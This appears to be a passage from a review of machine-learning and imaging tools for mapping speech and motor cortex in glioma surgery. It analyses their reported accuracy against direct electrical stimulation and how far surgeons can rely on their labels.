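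The researchers also ran permutation tests, which compare a classifier with others trained on shuffled labels. Both classifiers did significantly better than chance (p = 0.0001 for glioblastoma), so the glioblastoma recordings may contain some information about function. But a classifier trained on shuffled labels can score below a program that never gives a warning, because it raises random false alarms. Doing better than the shuffled-label classifiers therefore does not show that the glioblastoma classifier found enough positive sites to be useful.

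The poster and the preprint therefore agree on slow-growing gliomas but conflict on glioblastomas. Both come from the same research group and probably share many patients, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The researchers do not state in the poster's abstract whether they kept each patient's sites together when they divided the data. If they did not, leakage could have raised both scores. For glioblastoma, the later, more cautious result is safer to rely on, although a small number of positive sites could hide a weak difference.

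More data from the same group may settle this. Another abstract, *Localization of critical speech areas in glioma-infiltrated brain cortex* (Ambati, Aabedi and colleagues, 2025), reports 100 positive sites among 1,393 tested in 98 operations. The answer matters in practice because the group is already developing GlioSense, a tool meant to find speech areas without stimulation (UCSF Weill Institute for Neurosciences, *Improved Precision of Brain Tumor Surgery Through AI-Guided Brain Mapping*).

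Some evidence from scans is also consistent with a difference between the genetic types. *Functional connectivity between tumor region and resting-state networks as imaging biomarker* found that regions infiltrated by recurrent IDH-mutant gliomas kept stronger links with the rest of the brain than those infiltrated by IDH-wildtype gliomas (p = 0.028). The average connectivity score was 6.9 for oligodendrogliomas, 5.5 for IDH-mutant astrocytomas and 4.9 for glioblastomas. But the scores overlapped widely, and they came from fMRI, so more severe uncoupling in glioblastomas could account for some of the difference.

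### Predicting hand movement from a resting scan

The primary motor cortex varies little in position, so it should be one of the easier areas for software to label. In 2021, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested a neural network on 109 patients with tumours around the central sulcus (*Machine learning may predict individual hand motor activation from resting-state fMRI*). They had trained it on 47 healthy people to predict, from a resting scan, which areas would be active when a person moved their hand. They compared each patient's predicted map with that patient's task fMRI.

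They measured agreement with the Dice coefficient:

D = 2 × overlap / (size of predicted area + size of task area).

The overlap score is 1 if the two areas match exactly and 0 if they do not overlap. The network's maps agreed with task fMRI better than did maps from independent component analysis, the older method of splitting a resting scan into networks. This held for patients with and without weakness, so the network had some success in patients unlike those it was trained on.

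Agreement was significantly lower on the tumour side than on the healthy side. The gap was largest in gliomas, which infiltrate the brain, and smaller in metastases and in meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain and mostly push it aside. Displacement alone therefore probably does not explain the network's errors. Niu and colleagues suggest that uncoupling may affect resting and task scans differently.

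Task fMRI is an unreliable reference near a tumour, so comparing the network with it could make the network look worse or better than it is. Suppose a working hand area gives no signal on the task scan. If the network correctly predicts activity there, the comparison counts this as an error. If uncoupling has also removed the signal from the resting scan and the network predicts no activity, the comparison counts this mistake as a success. Only stimulation could show which of these happened, and the study did not use it as the reference.

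### One score for different tumours

Niu and colleagues' overall result was good, and the weakness appeared only when they compared sides and tumour types. A single score can hide a much larger failure. Suppose a tool finds 90% of positive sites in IDH-mutant gliomas but only 30% in IDH-wildtype glioblastomas, and that 80% of the positive sites in the test come from IDH-mutant tumours. Its overall sensitivity is

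0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

A surgeon who relied on the 78% average for a glioblastoma patient would expect the tool to miss about one positive site in five, but it would miss seven in ten. The average also depends on the mix of patients, so the same tool would have a much lower average at a hospital that treats mostly glioblastomas.

A pooled AUC can also mislead by being higher than the AUC for any single tumour type. For example, a dataset might have 100 sites from each of two types, with 20 positive sites in the first and 5 in the second. A tool that scores sites only by tumour type, with the first type scored higher, cannot separate positive from negative sites within either type, so its AUC is 0.5 in each. Across all 200 sites its AUC is 0.67, because most of the positive sites come from the first type.

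A speech classifier trained on ECoG recordings from all gliomas together could partly learn to recognise the tumour instead of speech function, because the recordings also contain information about the tumour. In *Differentiation of tumor versus peritumoral cortex in gliomas by intraoperative electrocorticography*, researchers trained classifiers to separate tumour, nearby cortex and healthy cortex using recordings from 708 electrode contacts. They also found differences between two kinds of IDH-mutant glioma, astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas.

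Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting sensitivity and specificity for each tumour type, along with the number of positive sites behind each figure. A tool that found all four positive sites in a glioblastoma test set could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 40%. Surgeons would also need to know which figure applies to their patient, and at a first operation they may not yet have the tumour's genetic result.

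## What the reported accuracy figures mean for a surgeon

Even when researchers report a score for each tumour type, its meaning depends on what they counted as correct. In many papers on labelling tools, a label counts as correct if it agrees with another scan or with a map averaged over many people. Fewer papers compare the tool's labels with DES results in the same patient.

### When the answer key is another scan

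In 35 tumour patients, the neural network that Luckett and colleagues built for resting-state fMRI reached an AUC of about 0.95 for both Broca's and Wernicke's areas. But this AUC measures agreement with a map pooled from published fMRI studies, not how often stimulating the marked places would disrupt speech.

*Language task-based fMRI analysis using machine learning and deep learning* defines a perfect score as full overlap with each person's task fMRI map. A model with that score would reproduce all of the scan's errors, including both missed sites and false alarms.

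Measured accuracy can change with the reference used to judge it, even if the scans stay the same. *Mapping language function with task-based vs. resting-state functional MRI* compared both kinds of scan with language regions from two reference sources, pooled fMRI studies and stimulation mapping.

| Area | Type of scan | AUC against pooled fMRI | AUC against stimulation regions |
|---|---|---|---|
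| Broca's | Resting-state | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Broca's | Task | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Wernicke's | Resting-state | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Wernicke's | Task | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Resting-state fMRI scored more than 0.1 lower in both areas when the reference regions came from stimulation. In Broca's area the ranking of the two scans reversed, so a hospital choosing between them would pick a different one depending on which reference regions it used. In Wernicke's area, task fMRI did no better than guessing against the stimulation regions. The researchers had fixed these regions in advance rather than taking them from each patient's own operation, so even the scores in the last column do not measure how well a scan finds one person's language sites.

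Gürcan, Gezici and colleagues tested task fMRI against DES in eight right-handed tumour patients (*How Causal Are Language-Related fMRI Activations*, poster presented on 7 March 2026). They used several language tasks to find active clusters, then stimulated the clusters and the surrounding cortex during awake surgery. Stimulation disrupted language at 50 of 98 points (51%). Inside the clusters, 20 of 38 stimulations disrupted it (52.6%). Knowing that a point lay in an active cluster would therefore have given the surgeon almost no information about whether the patient needed it for language.

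The poster's counts do not quite agree. Gürcan and colleagues also report that 17 of the 50 positive points lay inside clusters, a sensitivity of 34%, but a count of 20 would give 40%. They may have counted stimulations for one figure and points for the other, so a point tested twice would count twice in the first. If 17 is right, 45% of the points inside the clusters were positive, compared with 55% of those outside, so the fMRI result was still of little use.

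Eight patients is a small sample. Half of all the points tested were positive, so the surgeons probably tested mainly where they expected to find language. If so, points outside the clusters were also unusually likely to be positive, which would make fMRI look less informative than it is across the whole exposed brain.

### Scores against stimulation

Other comparisons of task fMRI with DES have been more favourable. Morrison, Tam and colleagues (2016), in *Sources of Variation Influencing Concordance between Functional MRI and Direct Cortical Stimulation*, analysed eight glioma patients. fMRI had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 74% for language, and 85% and 81% for movement. Most errors were false alarms, which a surgeon can check.

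A high sensitivity means little if a method marks language areas in nearly everyone. In *Resting‐state functional magnetic resonance imaging versus task‐based activity for language mapping*, surgeons found language sites by stimulation in 32 patients. Resting-state fMRI identified the area in all 32 (100% sensitivity), and task fMRI in 21. But resting-state fMRI also showed language areas in 15 of the 18 patients in whom stimulation found none. Some of those areas may have been real but outside the tested cortex. Sensitivity does not measure how much cortex not needed for language the scan also marked.

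*A novel data-driven approach to preoperative mapping of functional cortex* (2013) tested an early neural network for resting-state scans against DES in six epilepsy patients. The AUC was 0.89 for movement and 0.76 for language when the researchers analysed positive sites in pairs, but 0.80 and 0.64 when they considered all positive sites. Surgeons often stimulate through two electrodes at once, so the paired analysis presumably treated each pair as one site, which makes a high score easier to get. An AUC of 0.64 is closer to guessing (0.5) than to a perfect score (1). The network also produced maps for seven tumour patients, but the researchers did not check these against stimulation.

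More recently, Viola, Moretto and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Functional Boundaries of the Speech Articulation Network*, included both positive and negative sites from glioma patients. They took the 32 points where stimulation had stopped speech in 25 patients and used each as a seed in that patient's own resting-state scan, which gave 32 networks. For each voxel, they calculated the share of networks that included it. With a cutoff of 41%, the speech map contained every voxel included in at least 13 of the 32 networks.

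The map contained 23 of the 30 positive points used for testing (77%) and left out 76 of the 89 negative ones (85%). The abstract rounds both figures to about 80%. With a lower cutoff of 25%, the map contained 26 of the positive points but left out only 47 of the negative ones. With a cutoff of 59%, it left out 82 negative points but contained only seven positive ones. The map did not contain every positive point at any of the cutoffs.

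Viola and colleagues built the map, chose the cutoff and measured the accuracy in the same patients, so the map would probably do somewhat worse in new patients. With only 30 positive points, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. This is also a group map, so its prediction at a given location is the same for every patient.

The choice of negative points may also matter. When building the networks, Viola and colleagues excluded 56 negative points that lay in or beside a tumour, which left 42. They tested the map on 89 negative points, so at least 47 of these must have been among those excluded. The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the map separates a speech site from the healthy cortex next to it, the distinction a surgeon most needs help with.

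### How close a label has to be

Reported accuracy also depends on how far a label can be from a positive site and still count as correct. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested an automated language map, made from resting-state scans of glioma patients, against 23 positive sites. The map covered 14 of them, a sensitivity of 60.9%. When the researchers extended the same map by 1 cm in every direction, it covered 20, or 87.0%.

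Adding a 1 cm margin greatly enlarges a marked area. A round patch of 1.5 square centimetres has a radius of about 0.7 cm. With the margin, the radius is 1.7 cm and the area is 9 square centimetres, six times as large. The patients in the 2008 UCSF language series had an average of 54 square centimetres of exposed cortex. Three separate patches of 1.5 square centimetres would cover about 8% of that area without the margin and half of it with the margin, so even patches placed at random would then include about half of the positive sites.

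The allowance can also use up the surgeon's safety margin. If surgeons left 10 mm of tissue around a label that was 10 mm off, they could cut right up to the site they meant to protect.

*Resting State Functional Networks in Gliomas* (Moretto, Luciani and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard such figures can be to interpret. The researchers measured the distance from 100 positive DES points in 28 patients to the matching resting-state network. The median distance was 0 mm for movement and sensation, vision, and speech articulation, and 1.6 mm for language. Yet only 41.7% of the language points were reported to lie within 8 mm of the network.

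The two language figures cannot describe the same distance. If the median is 1.6 mm, at least half of the points lie within 1.6 mm, and therefore within 8 mm, but the reported share within 8 mm is less than half. The researchers probably subtracted an 8 mm allowance before calculating the median. They describe this allowance as 5 mm for the gap between the probe's tips and 3 mm for the spread of current. The median language point would then have been nearly 10 mm from the network. The subtraction would also explain why the median was zero for the other three functions, where more than half of the points lay within 8 mm.

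Moretto and colleagues had no negative points, so they could not calculate specificity, and a map that covered the whole brain would have scored a perfect 0 mm. Their comparison with standard network templates is more useful. The templates lay a median of 10.7 mm from the language points, much further than the networks from the patients' own scans, so the patients' own activity added information.

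Smaller choices in scoring also affect the reported accuracy. Morrison and colleagues scored their maps by laying a grid of 5 mm squares over the exposed brain. When they shifted the grid a millimetre at a time, the sensitivity for language in the same patient typically varied by about 10 percentage points.

### From a score to a single warning

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a tool performs on sites whose status somebody already knows. A surgeon has the opposite problem, because the tool has given a label and the surgeon wants to know whether it is right. That also depends on how common positive sites are:

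P(positive | warning) = s · b / (s · b + (1 − t) · (1 − b)),

where s is the sensitivity, t is the specificity, and b is the share of tested sites that are positive.

Sanai and colleagues found 187 positive sites among 3,281 in 250 patients. Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity had labelled all 3,281 sites. No tool has done this, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

| | Positive on stimulation | Negative on stimulation | Total |
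|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gives a warning | 150 | 619 | 769 |
| Tool gives the all-clear | 37 | 2,475 | 2,512 |
| Total | 187 | 3,094 | 3,281 |

About 20% of the sites the tool flags would be language sites, and 98.5% of the sites it marks as negative would be correctly marked. Marking every site as negative would be 94.3% accurate, compared with 80% for the tool, but would miss every language site.

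A 98.5% chance that a cleared site is negative is less reassuring than it looks, because 94.3% of the sites were negative to begin with. An all-clear lowers the chance that a site is positive from 5.7% to 1.5%. Surgeons usually remove more than one site. If the risks were independent, a surgeon who removed ten cleared sites would have a 14% chance of removing at least one positive site.

The risk for a patient also depends on how many positive sites the patient has. With three, the chance that the tool misses at least one is

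1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%,

if the misses are independent. They may not be. A tool that relies on average anatomy could miss all three sites in a patient with an unusual layout and none in a typical patient. If it always missed all or none, 20% of such patients would have a miss, but each of them would lose the protection of every warning. To keep the chance of any miss below 5% with independent misses, the tool would need a sensitivity of about 98.3%.

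The same 80% tool would also give different results where positive sites are more common:

| Where the share comes from | Sites positive before labelling | Positive after a warning | Positive after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole UCSF series | 5.7% | about 20% | 1.5% |
| Test points in Viola and colleagues' study | 25% | 57% | 8% |
| Square with the most speech arrest at UCSF | 30% | 63% | 10% |
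| Points stimulated by Gürcan and colleagues | 51% | 81% | 21% |

A study with many positive sites makes warnings look more reliable than they would be across a typical exposed brain. All-clears look safest when researchers average over large areas where language is rare, but they are least safe in the frontal cortex where stimulation most often stops speech. About one all-clear in ten would be wrong there. The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are 80% everywhere, which is unlikely in practice, particularly as they may differ between tumour types.

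### Errors in the standard

All of these calculations assume the stimulation map is correct, but that map depends heavily on the task the patient performs. In *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of the Brain*, Ritaccio, Brunner and Schalk (2018) describe a comparison in which naming was the most sensitive task but, used alone, still missed 31% of the language sites in the temporal lobe and 31% in the frontal lobe. In two of Morrison and colleagues' patients, stimulation found no speech site while the patient counted but found one when the patient had to think of words.

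A scan can also look less accurate than it is if the patient does different tasks in the scanner and in surgery. In one of Morrison and colleagues' patients, fMRI had a sensitivity of 69% when the patient judged rhymes in both settings, but 18% when the researchers compared an fMRI map of counting with stimulation during rhyming.

Hospitals disagree on when a stimulated site counts as positive for language. Zhu, Korona and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical Cortical Stimulation for Language Mapping in Epilepsy Surgery*, reviewed 45 studies of 1,196 patients. Most studies required the current to disrupt language repeatedly, and one required errors in more than 75% of trials. Some counted slurred speech as a language error, while others treated it as a false positive caused by contracting muscles. The same patient could therefore have different maps at different hospitals, and a model trained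 on data pooled from those hospitals would learn a mixture of their rules.

If stimulation misses essential sites, a tool that correctly flags them can be scored as wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites are essential for language, but the surgeon tests only naming and finds 69 of them. A perfect tool would flag all 100, but the researchers would count 31 of its warnings as false alarms and report that only 69% were correct. A tool trained on the surgeon's results would learn to label those 31 sites safe, which would raise its score.

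Stimulation can also produce false positives, partly because current spreads. Ritaccio and colleagues note that stimulating the primary visual cortex in monkeys also activates several other visual areas. A patient might therefore fail to name an object because the current has disturbed a connected area, even though the patient could do without the cortex under the probe.

Patients also make mistakes by chance. Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026), in *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*, found that 19 patients misnamed or failed to name 7.7% of pictures when nobody was stimulating the brain. If a site counts as positive after errors in at least two of three tests, the chance that a harmless site tests positive is

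3 × 0.077² × 0.923 + 0.077³ = 0.017, or 1.7%.

In a series as large as UCSF's, that would produce about 50 false positives, more than a quarter of the 187 positive sites. The true number is probably lower, since UCSF examiners remove pictures that a patient cannot reliably name. Chance can also produce false negatives, since a site where the current causes an error half of the time has an even chance of being classed as negative.

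Most of the cortex also goes untested. Sanai and colleagues tested an average of 13 sites per patient, or about one for every 4 square centimetres of exposed cortex. When a tool flags an untested spot, researchers usually can't tell whether it was right, so they leave the spot out of the score.

Some patients lose language even though the surgeon has spared every positive site. In a survey of 56 epilepsy centres cited by Ritaccio and colleagues, 41% reported such lasting deficits, and more than half of these centres attributed them to a failure to identify crucial sites. The 41% refers to centres, not patients, so a centre with one such case in many years would count. Only half of the centres tested speech production, comprehension, naming and reading, and better testing might have prevented some of the deficits. Ritaccio and colleagues hold intellectual property in ECoG-based mapping, which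 competes with stimulation, so they stand to gain from evidence of its weaknesses.

### Correct answers that come late

Surgeons usually record only whether stimulation caused errors. Belkhir and colleagues argue that this discards information, because stimulation can slow a patient's answers without making them wrong. Their alternative, causal parametric mapping, relates the speed of each correct answer to where, when, for how long and how strongly the surgeon stimulated.

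The reasoning is that naming a picture takes several steps. The patient has to recognise the object, find the word, plan its sounds and say it. If the current briefly blocks one step, the later ones have to wait, and the right answer comes late.

Belkhir and colleagues analysed 2,236 naming trials, 867 of them with stimulation. Patients made errors in 14.1% of the stimulated trials and 7.7% of the others. Their correct answers were slower during stimulation, especially at sites within 8.5 mm of a place where the current had caused an error. Slowing was also greater at sites with strong white-matter connections to those places, which is further evidence that the effect of the current spreads along tracts.

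The delay also depended on when the current began. Towards the back of the temporal lobe and in the lower parietal lobe, which help to find the word, current slowed patients most when it began early. In the lower motor and sensory cortex, which controls speech movements, it slowed them most when it began late. Each extra 100 milliseconds of stimulation delayed correct answers by about 100 milliseconds when applied to parts of this speech-movement cortex, but by only 21 milliseconds when applied to part of the temporal lobe. Belkhir and colleagues interpret this to mean that every word must pass through the speech-movement areas, while other areas can share the work of the temporal one.

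The relation between stimulation duration and answer delay could arise partly because surgeons often keep the current on until the patient answers, so a slow answer can cause a long stimulation. Belkhir and colleagues reply that the relation differed between brain regions, and that at one spot in the speech-movement cortex, 35% of correct answers came only after the current had stopped. The surgeons' habits are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but a study that fixed the duration in advance would be a better test.

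If measuring response times works, researchers could score how involved each site is and train a tool to predict that score instead of a yes or no. Some warnings that now count as false alarms might turn out to mark sites where stimulation slows speech. Those sites could still be safe to remove, since a patient might name things a little more slowly for a while and then recover. Belkhir and colleagues say that errors should remain the main guide during surgery and that nobody has yet shown that measuring response times improves patients' outcomes.

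### Why stimulation remains the standard

The best evidence for the reliability of DES is how patients fare after surgery. In Sanai and colleagues' series, 56 of the 250 patients (22.4%) had new or worse language problems a week after surgery. Six months after surgery, only 4 of the 243 survivors (1.6%) still did. In many of these patients, the surgeons had relied on negative results alone. If those results had often been wrong, more patients should have had lasting deficits.

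The 1.6% does not measure how often a single negative result is wrong. The surgeons did not remove every negative site, and some patients may have recovered because other areas compensated for what they lost. Up to three of the four lasting deficits followed operations in which mapping found no language site in the lobe concerned. Subtle losses could have escaped notice, because clinicians judged the outcome by examining the patients, and Sanai and colleagues did not class mild problems, such as saying a wrong word, as aphasia. The study had no comparison group without mapping.

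Positive results are harder to check because surgeons normally leave those sites in place. Ritaccio and colleagues cite a series in which patients who lost part of a positive language site had permanent deficits. This supports treating such sites as essential, but it cannot show how many of them surgeons could safely remove.

None of the studies that scored scans against DES followed patients whose surgeons had relied on the scans alone. Moretto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether their maps improve surgical outcomes. They propose a large study comparing patients with and without resting-state maps, in both awake and asleep operations.

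## How far to rely on automated labels during an operation

Until someone runs such a study, how far a surgeon can rely on a label depends largely on whether they use it to plan the operation, to choose where to stimulate first, or to decide what to remove without stimulating. A wrong label that is harmless in one of these uses can cause the patient to lose their speech in another.

### Three uses for the same label

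During planning, labels help the surgeon decide where to open the skull, which way to approach the tumour and whether to wake the patient. Stimulation can correct many wrong labels later, but only if the plan includes it. If software wrongly places a patient's language on the right, the team might remove a left-sided tumour with the patient asleep, without testing speech. A false warning that a tumour lies in a functional area can also lead a surgeon to offer only a biopsy, so nobody finds out that the tumour was removable.

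Some researchers try to predict the outcome of a surgical plan instead of labelling cortex. In *Preoperative brain mapping predicts language outcomes after eloquent tumor resection*, Muir, Noll and colleagues (2025) studied 79 patients to estimate how individual surgical decisions would affect long-term language. Their method combines navigated TMS with diffusion scans. In an earlier version of the work, they traced language deficits to white matter damage, which a map of the cortex alone would not show.

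If labels only guide stimulation and the surgeon still tests every site before cutting, a wrong label changes only the order of the tests. That order matters if the patient tires before testing is finished. An accurate label can also lead the surgeon to a positive site early, which confirms that the current and the task are working and makes later negative results more believable.

Changing the order in which sites are tested saves little time if the surgeon still tests all of them. Most of the time saved comes from skipping sites that the software labels as non-functional, where the surgeon relies on the label instead of stimulation. A team that wants to use the labels only as guidance therefore has to decide beforehand which sites it will stimulate regardless of what the software shows.

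When a surgeon relies on an automated label instead of stimulation, and the label wrongly marks tissue as safe to remove, the surgeon cuts out tissue the patient needs. If the patient is awake and talking, the team may notice speech failing during the removal, but some of the damage may already be permanent. If the patient is asleep, the team sees the first sign of damage only after surgery. When the label wrongly marks tumour as functional tissue, the surgeon leaves it behind, and nobody learns that the label was wrong.

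Software only has to rank likely functional sites above unlikely ones to guide stimulation, but to replace stimulation it has to identify sites where the chance of harm is close to zero.

### Guidance or replacement

*Electrocorticographic Detection of Speech Networks in Glioma-infiltrated Cortex*, a paper by UCSF researchers, proposes using classifiers to direct surgeons to priority regions and so speed up stimulation. The UCSF Weill Institute for Neurosciences describes a more ambitious goal for GlioSense, which is to predict speech areas from brain recordings "without relying on traditional electrical stimulation".

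One argument for replacing stimulation is that it can harm patients. In *Glioma-induced neural functional remodeling in the hand motor cortex*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that frequent stimulation can cause seizures and deficits after surgery. Silva de Camargo and colleagues call ECoG a possible complement or "viable alternative" to stimulation.

Others keep stimulation as the final test. Vintimilla Rivadeneira and Leon-Rojas (2025), in *Advances in Preoperative and Intraoperative Technologies for Safe Resection of Gliomas*, recommend treating scans as hypotheses that the surgeon confirms or corrects by stimulation. If fMRI shows no function at a site but stimulation does, they would follow the stimulation. *Intraoperative language mapping guided by real time visualization* (2024) reports one patient whose live ECoG map agreed with stimulation, and suggests using such maps to pick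 stimulation targets.

The evidence supports using automated labels to guide stimulation mapping much better than it supports using them to replace it. The UCSF classifiers could distinguish positive from negative sites in IDH-mutant gliomas but not, in the later analysis, in IDH-wildtype glioblastomas. In a glioblastoma, a surgeon who used the labels to guide mapping would lose some time, but one who used them instead of mapping could remove a speech site without warning.

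### Where awake surgery is unavailable

The best argument for replacing awake mapping with automated labels is that some patients cannot have awake surgery. Many hospitals lack the staff for it, and their surgeons already operate near language areas using anatomy alone. Imperfect labels could still prevent some of the resulting deficits.

An automated labelling tool could protect one surgeon's patients and endanger another's, depending on how each surgeon would have operated without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients each have one speech site near their tumour and a tool detects 80% of such sites. A bold surgeon working from anatomy would remove the site in 30 patients. If that surgeon removes the same tissue but spares whatever the tool flags, only 6 patients lose the site. A cautious surgeon would have left the whole area alone. If that surgeon now removes everything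 the tool doesn't flag, 20 patients lose the site, although more of their tumour comes out.

Hospitals without awake surgery are also the least able to notice errors, because they cannot check a label against language stimulation. If nobody tests the patient's language carefully before and after surgery, the team may miss a mild deficit or blame a severe one on the tumour. The hospital then has no way to learn that the tool works badly for its patients, who may speak other languages or have larger tumours than the patients in the training data.

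A safer rule for such hospitals would be to act on the tool's warnings but ignore its all-clears, so that it could only make a surgeon more cautious. Surgeons would then leave some tumour behind unnecessarily, because most warnings are false where language sites are rare.

GlioSense would not remove every barrier to access, because it still needs electrodes on the brain and someone to run the recording. Its developers would also have to test it on patients under general anaesthesia before hospitals could use it on them, because anaesthetics change the brain's electrical activity. Surgeons can still use stimulation to map movement in these patients. In *Resection of high-grade glioma involving language areas assisted by multimodal techniques*, surgeons combined stimulation with monitoring of the nervous system and MRI during the operation.

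### Whether patients do better

The largest published series of operations planned with Quicktome has no comparison group. *Connectomics in brain tumor surgery* (Sistiaga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 192 operations on 173 patients at two New York hospitals. The researchers measured daily functioning on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median was 80 both before surgery and three months after. The median can stay the same even when some patients get worse, and the study could have missed cognitive losses because it included no formal cognitive testing. The researchers also left out cases in which Quicktome had failed to process the scan. They state that they did not design the study to show whether the maps changed the surgery or its results.

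Some studies compare deficits, but so far mainly in conference abstracts. In one, summarised by Omniscient Neurotechnology, which sells Quicktome, no patients had new deficits after surgery planned with the software and performed through a narrow tube, compared with 43.8% of a control group. The summary does not include patient numbers. The smallest control group that could produce 43.8% is 16 patients, 7 of them with deficits. It is also unclear whether the control patients had surgery through a tube, so the tube may explain some of the difference.

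Another abstract in the summary comes closer to testing whether automated labels can replace awake surgery. It compares awake surgery with Quicktome-guided surgery under general anaesthesia for gliomas in language areas, and reports that both preserved language and movement to a similar degree. This was a pilot study, and small studies can easily miss a difference. For example, if a method caused lasting deficits in 10% of patients, there would still be a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of seeing none in a group of 15.

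Older planning methods have been studied more extensively. Vintimilla Rivadeneira and Leon-Rojas cite a pooled analysis of 68 studies with 3,280 patients. New deficits occurred in 11% of patients whose surgeons planned with fMRI and 21% of those whose surgeons did not. Hospitals that use fMRI probably differ in other ways too, which could explain some of the gap. The benefit was greatest when surgeons also used tract imaging and stimulation, so the result supports adding a map to stimulation but provides little evidence about replacing stimulation with a map.

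*The Frontal Aslant Tract and Supplementary Motor Area Syndrome* (Briggs, Allan and colleagues, 2021) tested a change in planning more directly. The senior surgeon began displaying the frontal aslant tract, which connects the supplementary motor area to the lower frontal lobe, so that he could avoid cutting it. Temporary weakness and loss of speech then occurred in 2 of 22 patients, compared with 11 of 23 before the change. Lasting deficits fell from three to none, which could be chance (p = 0.23). The surgeon had also gained experience in the meantime, which may explain part of the improvement. The software showed where a known tract was but did not predict which cortex the patient needed.

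Reviews of AI tools have found the same gap. Kazemzadeh (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in preoperative brain mapping for functional neurosurgery*, reports that prospective trials are lacking and that most evidence comes from past records at single hospitals. Mut, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, reviewed ten studies and found AI more promising for predicting how much tumour surgeons could remove than for predicting deficits.

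### When to trust a label least

The evidence on brain variation, reorganisation and distorted signals points to six situations in which a surgeon should be most suspicious of a label.

| Situation | Why the label may be wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Second operation | In one series, 43% of positive sites had not been positive the first time | Stimulating old negative sites again |
| Old scan | Tumour growth and surgery have moved tissue since | A new scan, which corrects positions but not every signal |
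| Glioblastoma | Abnormal vessels weaken fMRI, and ECoG may not separate positive from negative sites | Stimulation, and accuracy figures for glioblastoma alone |
| Tumour inside a language area | Some tools give infiltrated tissue no functional label | Stimulating the infiltrated cortex |
| Unusual language dominance | Training data contain few examples, and uncoupling can imitate a shift | A Wada test or MEG, then stimulation |
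| Patient group missing from the training data | The model may have learned from other languages, ages, diseases or scanners | Tests on similar patients whom the model has not seen |

These situations often overlap. A patient with a recurrent glioblastoma in Wernicke's area and a four-year-old scan fits at least four of the rows. Some situations are also hard to recognise in time. For example, nobody may suspect that a right-handed patient's language areas are on the right side of the brain.

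Unlabelled tissue needs particular care. The classifier behind Quicktome, for example, can leave tissue in the lesion unlabelled. If a screen shows functional areas in colour and everything else in grey, a surgeon could assume that grey tissue is safe to remove when the software has simply not labelled it.

### A recurrent tumour and an old scan

In an invented case, a right-handed woman had a low-grade glioma removed from her left frontal lobe four years ago. The tumour has grown back along the rear edge of the cavity, close to the lower end of the motor fold. Her only functional labels come from a resting-state scan made before the first operation. The software labelled one patch near the motor fold as a speech site and marked the cortex just above it as clear.

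The old scan shows tissue that is no longer there, and the tissue around the cavity has moved. The team can align the old scan with a new structural one, but the alignment may be off by several millimetres before the operation starts.

Her speech sites may also have changed. Suppose that 30% of sites in this part of the frontal lobe were positive at the time of the scan, and that the software had 80% sensitivity and specificity. A flagged site then had a 63% chance of being positive, and a cleared one had a 10% chance. To update these figures, let r be the share of positive sites that stay positive and g the share of negative sites that become positive:

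P(positive now) = P(positive then) × r + P(negative then) × g.

In the UCSF series of repeat operations, r was 59% and g was 1%. In Picart and colleagues' series, r was 42% for language. Gains were much more common than in the UCSF series, but the counts aren't enough to calculate g, so the last column assumes 10%.

| Old label | At the time of the scan | Now, at UCSF rates | Now, with more gains |
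|---|---|---|---|
| Speech site | 63% | 38% | 30% |
| Cleared | 10% | 7% | 13% |

The old warning is now much weaker evidence of speech function, but the flagged patch is still far too likely to carry speech for the surgeon to remove it untested. The cleared cortex may be slightly safer or slightly less safe than before, depending on how often cortex gains a speech function. Its risk could therefore be above or below 10%, the cutoff that applies when removing a speech site is nine times as bad as sparing a harmless one. These figures leave out the error in matching the scans, so the real uncertainty is larger.

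The old labels can still help the surgeon decide the order of testing. She or he could start at the flagged patch, then test the cortex above and behind it, because speech sites in this region tended to move that way in the series by Ng and colleagues. The surgeon also needs to test every other site on the planned route. If nothing disrupts speech, stimulating the nearby face area can show whether the current is working. If the hospital kept the stimulation map from the patient's first operation, it would be a better starting point than the software's labels.

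A new functional scan would be up to date, but if the tumour has become more aggressive, abnormal vessels may hide activity that the first scan showed. The connections that software measures can change too. In *Enhancing brain tumor surgery precision with multimodal connectome imaging*, Shah, Duehr and colleagues (2025) rescanned two patients after surgery in language areas. The links connecting areas 44 and 45 to the rest of the language network had changed, although both patients spoke as well as before or better.

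### Probabilities, abstention and conformal prediction

Showing probabilities instead of yes or no helps only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the sites given a 30% chance turn out to be positive. A model calibrated mostly on low-grade gliomas may not be calibrated for glioblastomas, so developers need to check calibration separately for each tumour type.

Software can also return "unknown" for a site where its confidence is low. This is useful only if the surgeon then stimulates or spares the site. Developers should report how often the software returns "unknown" as well as its accuracy on the remaining sites, because a tool could score well by labeling only the easy ones.

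Conformal prediction is a way to decide when to abstain. Researchers set aside n calibration sites with known stimulation results, which the model has not seen. For each site they calculate

s = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct label,

so a confident mistake scores close to 1. They choose an acceptable error rate, α, and rank the scores from smallest to largest. The cutoff, q, is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new site, the software calculates a score for "positive" and one for "negative", as if each were correct, and returns every label that scores q or less.

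With 99 calibration sites and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the software keeps any label with a probability of at least 30%. A site with a 10% chance of being positive gets only the label "negative". A site with a 40% chance gets both labels, which is the surgeon's cue to stimulate.

The returned labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, because a poor model returns both labels more often. The guarantee holds only if the new site is exchangeable with the calibration sites, which roughly means that all of them could be random draws from the same population. Sites from one patient resemble each other, so a guarantee for new patients requires calibration data from many patients.

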